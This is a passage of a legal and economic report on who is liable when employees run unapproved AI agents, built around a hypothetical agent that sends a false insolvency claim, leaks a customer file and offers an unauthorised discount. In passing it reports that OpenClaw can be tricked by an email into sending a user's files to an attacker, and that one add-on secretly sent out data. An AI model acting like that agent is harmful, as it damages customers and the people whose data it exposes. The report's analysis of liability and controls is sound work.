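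Higher damages would not make the firm look for hidden agents. If courts doubled every award, the firm would pay $600,000 if it didn't look and $950,000 if it did. Arlen and Kraakman make the same point with an example in which employees commit five wrongs, each with a one-in-five chance of detection, if the firm does not monitor, and three wrongs, each with a one-in-two chance, if it does. The firm expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, whatever the size of the fine.

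Their argument applies only to measures that make the firm easier to catch, not to preventive measures, which make a wrong harder to commit without changing the odds of detection. Blocking outside apps by default is preventive. If it also cost $50,000 and halved the harm, but victims could still trace only 30% of what remained, the firm would pay $200,000 in total and would choose to block. Strict liability may therefore encourage firms to restrict their settings more than to search for agents already connected.

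Strict liability alone can also make a firm search if victims can trace most harms without the firm's help. In the example, searching costs the firm $500,000 in all, so it saves the firm money if the firm would otherwise owe more than that, which happens once victims can trace over half of the harms. The false statement about insolvency is easy to trace because it came from the distributor's own address, but people whose personal data leak may never learn which firm lost it. A firm that worries mainly about false emails therefore has more reason to search than one that worries mainly about leaks.

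### Rules that would reward looking

A law could reduce the liability of firms that search for hidden agents. If it halved their liability, the firm in the example would pay $225,000 plus the $50,000 cost of the search, slightly less than the $300,000 it pays now. But a customer with a $200,000 loss would recover only $100,000. Doubling the liability of firms that don't search would also lead the firm to search, and victims would still be fully compensated.

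| Rule | Firm's yearly cost if it doesn't look | Firm's yearly cost if it looks | Cheaper choice for the firm | Loss left with victims after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $300,000 | $500,000 | Not looking | $700,000 |
| Strict liability, where victims can trace 90% of harms anyway | $900,000 | $500,000 | Looking | $50,000 |
| Half liability for firms that look | $300,000 | $275,000 | Looking | $275,000 |
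| Double liability for firms that don't look | $600,000 | $500,000 | Looking | $50,000 |
| Strict liability, but victims can't use records of the search | $300,000 | $200,000 | Looking | $350,000 |
| Negligence, where looking counts as reasonable care | $300,000 | $50,000 | Looking | $500,000 |

Arlen and Kraakman favour a mixture, which they call composite liability. A firm that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays a high penalty, and a firm that does all three pays a lower one. The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, which here is $500,000 divided by 0.9, or about $556,000. On average, a firm that looks for hidden agents then pays exactly the amount of harm its agents cause others. Courts would need to estimate the chance of detection to set these penalties, and ordinary civil damages only cover the victim's loss, so the rule would probably need a statute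 to apply to shadow agents.

A negligence rule gives the firm the strongest reason to look for hidden agents, because looking frees it from all liability. But victims then bear any remaining harm, and the firm has no reason to take precautions beyond what the court requires. The court must also decide how much looking is reasonable. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly drawn duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They warn, though, that uncertainty about the standard can make firms monitor too much or too little.

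A separate duty to keep logs would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a log exists more easily than whether staff searched hard enough. It would also give the firm a reason to search. Suppose the logs let victims trace 90% of the harms whether or not anyone at the firm reads them. The firm would then pay $900,000 if it ignored the logs and $500,000, including the cost of the search, if it used them to find agents. Without logs it pays only $300,000, so the expected penalty for not keeping them would have to be more than $200,000. The SEC's fines for missing WhatsApp messages worked in a similar way, since they didn't depend on any client having lost money.

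A monitoring duty that courts can check also makes a firm's threats to monitor more believable. Staff often can't tell whether anyone is watching. Arlen and Kraakman argue that under strict liability a firm gains from announcing that it monitors but may gain little from actually monitoring, and that employees can work this out. The problem is smaller for shadow agents, because a firm that finds one can disconnect it before it does more harm, whatever staff believed about monitoring.

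American criminal law already uses a composite system. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that since the federal Sentencing Guidelines for organisations came into force in 1991, the United States has moved from strict vicarious liability towards judging firms by their internal compliance systems. Arlen and Kraakman support the approach but think the discounts are often too small. A large firm may get only half off its fine for reporting a wrong, cooperating and accepting responsibility, so if it thinks the government has less than a 50% chance of finding out, it does better to keep quiet. For example, a firm that finds a shadow agent has done $500,000 of harm, and has a 30% chance of being caught, would pay $150,000 on average by staying silent and $250,000 by reporting it with the 50% discount.

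### What changes when the agent is software

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, though they think the basic structure also suits accidents under strict liability. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, concludes that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and penalties) work less well on AI agents.

Incentives work on people because people want things such as money. An AI agent doesn't lose anything when its user pays damages. Its mistakes also tend to come from a lack of competence, so a bonus or a fine would address the wrong problem. Dana's agent, for example, wasn't trying to gain anything when it wrote a false sentence about a customer. Kolt warns against giving agents financial interests, because they would then have conflicts of interest with their users. Penalties can still influence Dana, the distributor and the vendor, so the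 economic models remain useful when applied to the people and firms around the agent.

Kolt's doubts about monitoring weaken the example above more. Agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can supervise, and they may do things nobody would think to check for. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. A search would also have come too late to stop Dana's agent. If looking prevented only a fifth of the harm, the firm that looked would owe $720,000 under strict liability. Even with its liability halved, it would pay $410,000 including the search, so it would again choose not to look. The discount needed to make a firm look may therefore depend on the type of agent.

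Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that if courts applied agency law to AI without adjusting it, operators could escape liability by not controlling their agents. This is because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has. The distributor might argue that it had no control over software it had never heard of. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That test counts against the distributor, which could have blocked outside apps and has far more money than Dana, and against the vendor, which could have changed how the agent worked.

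Software, unlike human staff, can record everything it does, but a shadow agent's records are likely to be on the vendor's computers. A law that made vendors keep those records, and release them to victims and to the firm whose account the agent used, would raise the share of harms that victims could trace without any effort by the employer. In the example, raising that share makes strict liability sufficient.

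Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss the argument that vendors should be strictly liable because users usually can't judge or repair an agent's defects. But they point out that vendors can't predict how people will use their products. They propose that the law set a default for who is liable and that vendors and users divide the risk by contract. That doesn't help the distributor, which couldn't negotiate because it didn't know that Dana had signed up.

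### Evidence from environmental audits

The invented numbers show that a firm can have a reason not to look, but not how many firms have one. Nobody has measured what share of the harm from shadow agents victims can trace, or how much of that harm a search prevents. The calculation also assumes that managers weigh costs this way. Managers who say in a survey that they can't see unapproved agents may have chosen not to look, or may not know how.

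The closest real test comes from American pollution law. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) report in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that firms that audited themselves and corrected the violations they found could still face significant fines for them. After firms asked for protection, several states kept audit documents out of court, and some proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations. In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead introduced a penalty discount. The agency reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a firm finds through a documented audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days, according to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*

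The results are mixed. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report a survey of facilities which found that the state laws had changed neither how much firms audited nor how much they disclosed. Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, which had a rival policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations firms disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor, as the reporting calculation above would predict, since a discount may be worth taking for a small violation but not for a large one that the regulator is unlikely to discover.

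A later comparison of toxic emissions across states found a clearer effect. Pollution tended to fall where states protected audit records but rose where they gave firms sweeping immunity, probably because immunity left firms with less reason to prevent violations. This supports reducing, but not eliminating, liability for firms that look for shadow agents. However, the states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways. Factories also face government inspectors, whereas harm from a shadow agent usually comes to light through a victim or an insider.

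Nobody appears to have tested whether liability makes firms search for shadow agents. A researcher would need to know how often firms check their lists of connected apps before and after a change in the law, and firms don't publish that.

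## Company bans, approvals and monitoring

In early 2026, some firms restricted OpenClaw without waiting for a lawsuit. OpenClaw is the personal agent that Summer Yue of Meta later connected to her inbox. According to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, an extract from a Wired report, Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his internet company, Massive, about the agent on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. "Please keep Clawdbot off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts," he wrote, using the product's original name.

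Three days later an employee of Valere, a software company, mentioned OpenClaw in an internal channel for new tools. The company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. A week later the chief executive, Guy Pistone, let a research team run it on an old computer to look for flaws. The team advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel. It also warned that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked", for example by an email that tells the agent to send copies of the user's files to a hacker. Pistone gave his staff 60 days to find out whether they could make OpenClaw safe.

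The ban at Meta came from one executive, who spoke anonymously, and applied only to his own team. He had told them to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, described this as a ban by Meta itself.

Whether these bans cover someone like Dana depends on their wording. Grad's message mentions both hardware and accounts, so it would cover an online agent connected to a work mailbox. The Meta executive's order, as reported, covered laptops, so it might not cover Dana's agent, which never ran on one.

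### Approval lists, registers and separate accounts

A ban on a named product also goes out of date quickly. OpenClaw had been through two other names by mid-February. Many firms therefore keep a list of approved tools and forbid the rest, as Dana's distributor does. *Shadow AI explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, recommends three categories: approved, approved with limits on the data staff may enter, and prohibited.

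A firm can also sort requests by what the agent will do. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), describes a heavily regulated organisation that lets teams with low-risk projects go ahead on their own with approved tools. Medium-risk projects run on platforms with built-in controls, and only high-risk ones go to a committee. The organisation later checks whether a project has become riskier. Under such a system, a tool that Dana could freely use to summarise invoices might need approval before it wrote to customers. Alex Tyrrell, a technology executive at Wolters Kluwer, says in IT Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) that IT departments usually approve a tool for one purpose, and that employees should know this.

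Some organisations also keep a register of the AI they use. The Californian hospital group Cedars-Sinai is building one that covers all its AI, including tools that staff adopted before it had a policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of 'shadow AI'*. A useful entry for an agent would name the person who answers for it and list the accounts it can reach. Otherwise an agent can keep running after the employee who started it changes jobs, with nobody knowing whether it is safe to switch off.

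A separate account for each agent makes the register easier to enforce. Okta's *What is shadow AI?* recommends giving every agent that connects to company data its own managed identity with limited permissions. The mail system then logs the agent's name instead of the employee's, and an administrator can suspend the agent without locking the employee out. The agent can also have fewer rights than the employee. Dana's firm could have set up an agent that could read only her forty overdue accounts in the customer database.

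Official guidance recommends much the same measures. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, require human approval at important points, and train the people who use it. As of February, NIST had not settled how firms should identify agents. The UK's NCSC puts more emphasis on removing the reasons staff use unapproved tools.

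Most of this advice assumes the firm knows it has an agent. Dana's agent would not have been listed in a register or had its own account.

### When each control would have caught Dana's agent

| Control | Effect on Dana's agent | Earliest time it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban | None, because Dana ignored it | Before the launch |
| Blocking outside apps by default | Keeps the agent out of the mailbox and the database | Before the first task |
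| Permission to write drafts but not to send | Leaves the emails for Dana to read | During the night |
| Scanning outgoing attachments | May stop the file on 2,000 people, but not the false statement or the discount | As the email leaves |
| Checking the list of connected apps | Finds the agent | A day or two after the launch |
| Monitoring work laptops | None, because the agent runs in the cloud | Never |

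Blocking outside apps would have been the most effective measure. When Dana clicked "Allow", she would have seen a message that she needed an administrator's approval. In Microsoft's system, she could have requested it from the same screen if the distributor had switched that option on.

An administrator who received the request could have approved only part of it. Microsoft has one permission for reading mail and writing drafts and another for sending. With only the first, the agent could have left Dana forty drafts for the morning. She might have spotted the sentence about the insolvent customer, the attachment and the 30% discount, or she might have sent all forty without reading them.

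The block would not have stopped Dana from giving the agent her password, or from using an AI browser that works inside a session where she is already logged in, like the Perplexity assistant that Amazon sued over. Adaptive Security's *Shadow AI Best Practices* (2026), another vendor's guide, warns that blocking AI companies' websites misses add-ons connected by OAuth and AI features inside software the firm has already approved.

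Laptop monitoring would be more useful against an agent that Dana had installed. Canale and Soulis built their detector to run every hour and to read, among other things, the files where an agent stores its settings, so it can find an agent that isn't running at the time. It shows the employee a notice they must acknowledge and records that they did, but it doesn't block the agent.

Attachment scanners look for patterns such as card or social security numbers, so the scan could easily miss a plain list of names and addresses. It cannot determine whether a customer is insolvent or what discount Dana may offer.

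### Evidence that the controls work

Evidence on these controls is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. Aona AI, which sells monitoring software, reports that staff at an Australian healthcare organisation sent 92.8% fewer prompts outside the approved tool 30 days after the organisation switched on Aona's guardrails. Aona does not name the customer, and sellers choose which customers to write about. The software can count only the prompts it sees, so the figure would also have improved if staff had moved to their own phones.

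Cognetryx, also a vendor, cites a Netskope finding that use of personal AI accounts at work in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year as organisations brought in managed tools. This is a bigger drop than Netskope recorded across all industries. But if the figures are shares of AI users, they can fall without anyone giving up a personal account. For example, if 82 of a hospital's 100 AI users have personal accounts and 150 colleagues then start using only the company tool, the share falls to about 33%.

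Jessica Lamb, a McKinsey partner who advises healthcare companies, told IT Brew that shadow AI was now "much less of a problem" because most organisations offer an approved language model and clearer rules. Lamb sees many organisations from the inside, but they are ones that pay for advice. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (2026) reported in September that no earlier study had assessed how clinicians use tools their institution does not provide, so there was little earlier data to show whether the problem had shrunk. Rader and Brownstein argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026) that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it.

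Bans have a poor reputation, based largely on what people say they would do. An opinion piece in TechRadar concludes that blanket bans fail, citing a survey by the software company Software AG in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. But the same result could mean that a ban would stop or discourage about half of them, which would be a large effect for a rule that takes almost no effort to write. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline policy, but the model's result depends on the numbers its makers put in.

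The case against elaborate approval procedures relies heavily on one company. The MIT briefing describes a global financial firm, under the pseudonym FinCo, whose staff began trying unapproved generative AI tools in late 2022. FinCo responded with principles, a policy, review committees and FinGPT, a secure in-house chatbot. The policy took nearly a year and involved hundreds of people. Regional committees met monthly and the corporate committee met quarterly. A prototype agent that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval, and employees needed two sign-offs to open FinGPT. Teams went back to unapproved tools, and van der Meulen and colleagues write that shadow AI then "spread more widely than before".

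The FinCo case suggests that some staff will go around a slow approval process, and the complaints about approval in Okta's survey are consistent with this. The case doesn't establish that firms with more governance have more shadow AI. The study is based on interviews with 17 FinCo leaders in 2025 and gives no count of users before or after the policy. Generative AI was spreading almost everywhere in those years, so unapproved use might have grown just as much under lighter rules. The leaders may also have blamed the committees for something that better and cheaper consumer tools would have caused anyway.

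Firms also differ on punishment. The Meta executive threatened dismissal. TechTarget describes a health system that has a code of conduct for AI but avoids penalties, relying on good approved tools and frequent announcements about them. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots. An approved chatbot would not have chased Dana's invoices overnight, so she would still have had a reason to look for an agent. A firm with many branches could run a better test by blocking outside apps in half of them for a few months and comparing the lists of connected apps between the two groups. It would also have to check whether work had moved to private accounts.

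### The distributor's own negligence

Firms' rules also matter in court because a claim of direct negligence concerns the employer's own conduct. Such a claim against the distributor can succeed even if Dana was acting outside the scope of her employment. Section 7.05 of the Third Restatement of Agency makes an employer liable for harm caused by its carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling staff, though many American courts also require the employee to have committed a wrong. The claimant must show that the distributor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

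The duty is easiest to establish for the leaked file, at least in some American states. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of 62,000 employees from a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of data it had collected and stored on internet-connected computers, and let the employees sue for purely financial losses. The people in Dana's file might argue that a distributor owes its customers the same duty. In England, they would do better to sue under data protection law. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), after hackers attacked a retailer, a High Court judge struck out a customer's negligence claim because data protection law already covered the retailer's duties.

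The customer whom the agent called insolvent would find it harder to show a duty, for the reason given earlier about purely financial loss.

If there is a duty, the court has to decide what reasonable care required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some employee's agent will do $300,000 of harm, an expected loss of $30,000. Blocking outside apps cuts the chance to 4%, saving $18,000 a year. If reviewing employees' requests costs $8,000 a year, the distributor should block the apps. If monitoring every device would then cut the chance from 4% to 2%, it would save another $6,000 a year. The distributor isn't careless to go without monitoring if it would cost $40,000 a year.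 Courts rarely have such figures, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula.

The distributor could still be liable even if plenty of firms leave Google's default settings alone. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

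### How a ban, training and logs affect the claim

The written ban helps the distributor a little, because it proves that the firm had thought about the risk and told its staff what not to do. But it also proves that the firm knew about the risk, and a claimant would ask why it left the settings open.

A company's ban on unapproved AI tools doesn't by itself make every use of one negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury it could treat the store's safety manual as evidence of what ordinary care required. Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may set stricter rules than the law requires, and that treating those rules as the legal standard would discourage companies from writing them.

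A ban is riskier for a company when managers know that staff ignore it. If Dana's manager had seen three of her colleagues use agents and said nothing, the distributor could not claim that it had no reason to expect a fourth to do so, and its failure to act would look deliberate. The manager's silence could also count as tacit approval, which would bring Dana's conduct closer to the scope of her employment. A firm with no ban could not be accused of ignoring its own rule, but it would have to explain why it had never considered the risk.

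Training has a similar effect. If Dana had taken a short course that explained why the firm restricts agents and how to request one, the distributor could show that it had done more than publish a document. The course would help the distributor little if the only way to request an agent was a form that nobody answered for six months, as at FinCo. A claimant who complains of poor training must also show that better training would have made a difference, which could be hard here because Dana knew about the ban and launched the agent anyway.

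Logs can support either party. It would greatly help the distributor if they showed that Dana had acknowledged a warning like the one Canale and Soulis designed and then carried on. A list that had shown an unapproved agent in the firm's mail system for eight months would help the claimant, because a court can hold a firm responsible for what it should have known. Firms may prefer not to look partly because of this risk, as the economic models predict. But not looking is a weak defence when the list is free and an administrator could read it in a few minutes.

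### Publicised incidents and foreseeable harm

A firm isn't negligent for failing to guard against a danger nobody could have known about. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two hospital patients were paralysed in 1947 after a disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Medical writers warned of this only later, so the hospital was not liable. Lord Justice Denning said the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

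An employer could have used that argument more easily in 2024 than it can now. By February 2026 firms were banning OpenClaw, and Yue had publicly described losing control of it. Goldman (2026) had also reported in Fortune a researcher's advice that the average user might want to stay away from it. Security experts in the same article saw the product as a preview of what businesses would feel pressure to adopt. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) warned that many users had left their OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. By then, according to TechRadar, Cisco researchers had found that the agent's top-ranked add-on secretly sent data to a stranger's server. The Vercel breach followed in April.

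A court would still ask what a distributor of ordinary size should have read. Few judges would expect a firm that sells goods to follow security blogs, but they are more likely to expect it to read notices from its software supplier. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft told customers that it was changing the default so that staff could no longer give most outside apps access to their mail. This gave customers reason to think the older, open setting was unsafe. A distributor that received those notices and then loosened the new default would have trouble claiming that the leak was a surprise.

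Courts usually require that a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of the same general type, though not the exact way it happened. The publicised incidents involve leaked data, stolen credentials and deleted files, so they are most relevant to the file containing 2,000 people's data. They do little to show that an agent libelling a customer was foreseeable. For that harm, the claimant would point to language models' well-known tendency to state false things, so the distributor's weaker knowledge of agents would matter less.

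### Agents that a careful firm would miss

The distributor's best argument is that no reasonable measure finds every hidden agent. Even the detector that Canale and Soulis built for this purpose usually missed agents that connected only occasionally. Stricter blocking may also push staff onto personal devices, which the employer has no right or ability to inspect. A firm that had to prevent every shadow agent would in practice have to cut its staff off from the internet.

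English law doesn't require a company to remove every risk. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a storm flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with oil. The owners spread all the sawdust they had, but it did not cover the whole floor, and a worker slipped and was injured. The House of Lords held that the owners had done enough and did not have to close the factory. By the same reasoning, a distributor would have done enough if it had blocked outside apps, answered approval requests within a day or so and read its list of connected apps each week, even if an employee then forwarded the customer list to a private account and ran an agent there.

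The argument is much weaker for the distributor that employs Dana, because her agent openly requested access and a single setting would have refused it. The distributor has a good answer to the narrower complaint that it never checked its list of connected apps, because the list would have shown the agent too late. A claimant would therefore probably lose on causation by relying on poor monitoring, but not by relying on the open settings.

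## How the loss is divided between employer, employee, vendor and insurer

The party a victim sues may not be the one that finally pays. Suppose the distributor has lost the disputes over all three of the agent's acts. It has paid $200,000 to the customer the agent called insolvent and $80,000 to the people in the leaked file, and it has honoured the $20,000 discount. It can now try to recover the $300,000 from Dana, the vendor or its own insurers.

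### Claims against Dana

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well as the employee. If Dana is legally responsible for the false statement, the customer could sue her for the full $200,000, although it can recover its loss only once. The customer would have little reason to sue her unless the distributor had gone bankrupt or had shown that she was acting outside the scope of her employment.

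An English employer that has paid a victim can sue the careless employee. The Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), a government committee's report, describes the leading case, *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). In 1949 a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked with him. The father won £1,600 from their employer. The employer's insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without its consent. They relied on subrogation, an insurer's right to use its policyholder's claims against whoever caused a loss. The House of Lords held that the son had broken a contractual duty to take care. By three votes to two, it refused to read into his contract a promise that the employer would protect him through insurance.

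The committee found very few similar cases. In one, a Sunderland court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years. Some employers had sued only to collect from the employee's own insurer. The committee thought that a reasonable employer would not charge staff for ordinary slips, and would usually dismiss someone guilty of serious misconduct rather than sue. Insurers also knew that such claims would damage industrial relations. In 1953 many of them agreed not to pursue employees who had injured a fellow employee unless the employer consented. That agreement would not help Dana, because her victims are outsiders.

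LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice* (2018), a student guide updated in March 2026, still treats the decision as good law, but English judges have shown some discomfort with it. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), a cleaning contractor had agreed to cover Ford's liability for an accident and tried to recover the money from the careless Ford employee. The Court of Appeal refused by a majority.

Dana took a risk her employer had forbidden, so she deserves less sympathy than a driver who made a mistake while reversing. Even if collecting payment was not her job, the distributor could ask for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a court divide a loss between parties liable for the same damage. But the court would also consider the distributor's fault in leaving its settings open. In a 1952 case over a patient's death, a hospital board recovered only part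 of the damages from an inexperienced doctor because the board was also to blame. If Dana has $30,000 in savings, the distributor would recover a tenth of the loss by winning in full, before legal costs.

### How California and Germany protect employees

California puts most of these losses on the employer. Section 2802 of its Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary losses they incur "in direct consequence of the discharge" of their duties, including court judgments and legal fees. In *Jacobus v. Krambo Corp* (2000), a finance officer spent $82,083 successfully defending himself against a colleague's sexual harassment claim after his employer refused to help. The California Court of Appeal held that the employer had to reimburse him.

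The test is whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment, and the court noted that an employee can be within that scope even when breaking the employer's direct orders. So if the customer sued Dana in California, the distributor could not refuse to protect her solely because she had broken its ban. The same test decides whether the distributor is vicariously liable. If it argues that Dana was within the scope of her employment, it must bear the loss, but if it argues that she was outside it, the customer may be left with a defendant who cannot pay.

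*Nicholas Labs., LLC v. Chen* (Oncidi, 2011) reports a ruling that section 2802 covers claims by third parties, but not a lawsuit by the employer itself. Section 2865 makes an employee "guilty of a culpable degree of negligence" liable to the employer for the resulting damage (Public.Law, *California Labor Code Section 2865*). If the distributor paid the customer and then sued Dana for the money, the two sections would conflict. A court could reasonably refuse to let the distributor recover the money, because section 2802 would have made it bear the loss if the customer had sued Dana.

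German courts divide the loss according to how badly the employee behaved. Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht (2024), an employment law journal, sets out the rule that the Federal Labour Court has developed:

| The employee's fault | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Very slight negligence | The employer |
| Ordinary negligence | Both, in shares that depend on the circumstances |
| Gross negligence | The employee, though courts may reduce the amount |
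| Intent | The employee |

An employee's liability has no fixed ceiling, but awards often come to between one and three months' gross pay. In February 2024 a court in Rhineland-Palatinate ordered a grossly negligent employee who earned €4,600 a month to pay €20,000 of a €67,570 loss. Another employee, who wrecked a company vehicle while driving drunk, paid €7,010 of a €16,718 loss.

A court would probably find Dana guilty of ordinary or gross negligence rather than intent (the last row), even though she broke the ban knowingly. Haufe, a German legal publisher, summarises a ruling that the employee's fault must relate to the damage as well as to the breach of duty. Dana meant to break the rule, but not to tell anyone that a customer was insolvent. If she earned $4,500 a month, three months' pay would be $13,500. Even at the same multiple of salary as in the Rhineland-Palatinate case, she would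 owe about $19,600.

The employer must also prove that the employee was at fault. In *8 AZR 116/14* (2015), heard by Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), a car-parts maker sued a clerk who had entered outdated production times, which led it to overpay people working from home. The court held that the company had to prove the clerk's fault. It sent the case back partly because the lower court had not considered whether his supervisor should have checked his work. Dana's lawyer would make the same argument about the open settings.

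Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, applies this rule to AI. According to the guide, an employer can blame an employee only if it has first trained them on the specific liability risks. If that is right, a distributor that only published a ban might recover nothing. Bitkom's members are mostly employers, so it has little reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

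The limits apply only between employer and employee, so a German customer could still sue Dana for the whole loss. She could generally require the distributor to cover its share, but that right would be worth little if the distributor were insolvent.

### Dismissal

Dismissing Dana would not recover any of the money, but the British committee thought dismissal was the most likely response to serious misconduct. Decisions on employees who used AI tools without approval are hard to find. In the closest one, Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* reports that an Australian tribunal upheld the dismissal of a developer named Wibmer, who had used AI to help write workplace messages. The tribunal objected to the messages, which it found disproportionate and lacking in nuance, so the case is weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat someone who started a banned agent and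 used it to write polite reminders.

In *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*, Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues (2026) give their opinion as lawyers on Australian employees who upload confidential documents to public AI services. They think an employer has a stronger case for dismissal if it had a clear rule, trained its staff and told them to use only approved systems. Its case is weaker if the employee had reasonable grounds to think the use was allowed, for example because they could reach the tool from a work device without restriction.

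Dana knew about the ban, so she would find it hard to claim she thought agents were allowed. A stronger defence would be to show that colleagues had used agents openly and kept their jobs. An employer that had tolerated the practice until it cost money would struggle to explain why only Dana's breach deserved dismissal.

### What the vendor's contract leaves the distributor

The vendor's software produced the false sentence, but the vendor's contract probably limits its share of the loss. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects businesses to divide losses caused by AI mainly through contracts. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If Dana's subscription cost $20 a month and had that cap, the vendor would owe at most $240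 under the contract.

The distributor may not be able to claim even that. Dana accepted the terms, and she had no authority to sign software contracts for the distributor. A work email address alone does little to suggest that she did, since almost everyone there has one. The customer is therefore probably Dana. That could change if she claimed the subscription on expenses and a manager who knew what it was kept approving it, because the distributor might then have ratified the contract.

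The distributor may not want to be the vendor's customer. It would gain a claim worth $240, but it would be bound by the cap and by any promise in the terms to indemnify the vendor. Online terms often include such a promise for business users. If the distributor's own customer, which appears to be insolvent, sued the vendor, the vendor might use that promise to pass the claim back to the distributor.

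Without a contract with the vendor, the distributor is not bound by the cap and could in theory recover far more, but it would need another legal basis for its claim. Under the 1978 Act, it could seek a contribution from the vendor only if the vendor was also liable to the customer for the same damage, which is unlikely if Dana chose a general-purpose assistant.

If the distributor had bought the agent officially, with a $30,000 annual licence and the same type of cap, it could have recovered at most a tenth of the $300,000. Large buyers can negotiate higher caps, and some vendors offer indemnities for particular claims, such as copyright infringement, but a firm can't get either for an agent it doesn't know it has.

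Even less can be claimed from the maker of a free open-source agent. The widely used MIT licence supplies software without any warranty and excludes its authors' liability. There may also be no company to sue. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator handed the project to an open-source foundation. An employee who runs such an agent usually connects it to a commercial AI model, whose provider has separate terms, but the provider could reply that someone else's program sent the email.

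### The new European product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer certain kinds of harm from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. In difficult technical cases, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective.

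The directive gives these rights only to individuals. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A person could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company that lost its customer database could not.

Almost none of Dana's $300,000 would qualify under the directive. The customer that lost $200,000 is a company, and both its loss and the $20,000 discount are purely financial. The leaked file contains individuals' data, but a breach of privacy counts as damage only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

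According to A&O Shearman, Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing how the Act should treat software.

### Which insurance policies might respond

Different policies cover the three losses. The false statement about insolvency fits best under general liability insurance, which businesses buy mainly for injuries and damaged property. The standard American policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, and it insures employees for acts within the scope of their employment. American insurers generally cannot use subrogation against someone they insure, so Dana would be safer under American law than the lorry driver was in England.

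Cyber insurance is the coverage most likely to apply to the leaked file. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that some privacy losses may also fall under professional or general liability policies, although many general liability policies now exclude data breaches.

The discount is the hardest loss to insure. Li, an actuary, describes an agent that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, and places that error under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. But Li's agent works for a claims adjuster, and the distributor, which sells goods, may not have that type of policy. An insurer could also argue that selling something too cheaply is a business loss, not a liability to pay damages.

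Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes AI losses. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks in this category. A policyholder with silent cover has a reasonable claim, since the insurer has no AI exclusion to invoke.

### AI exclusions

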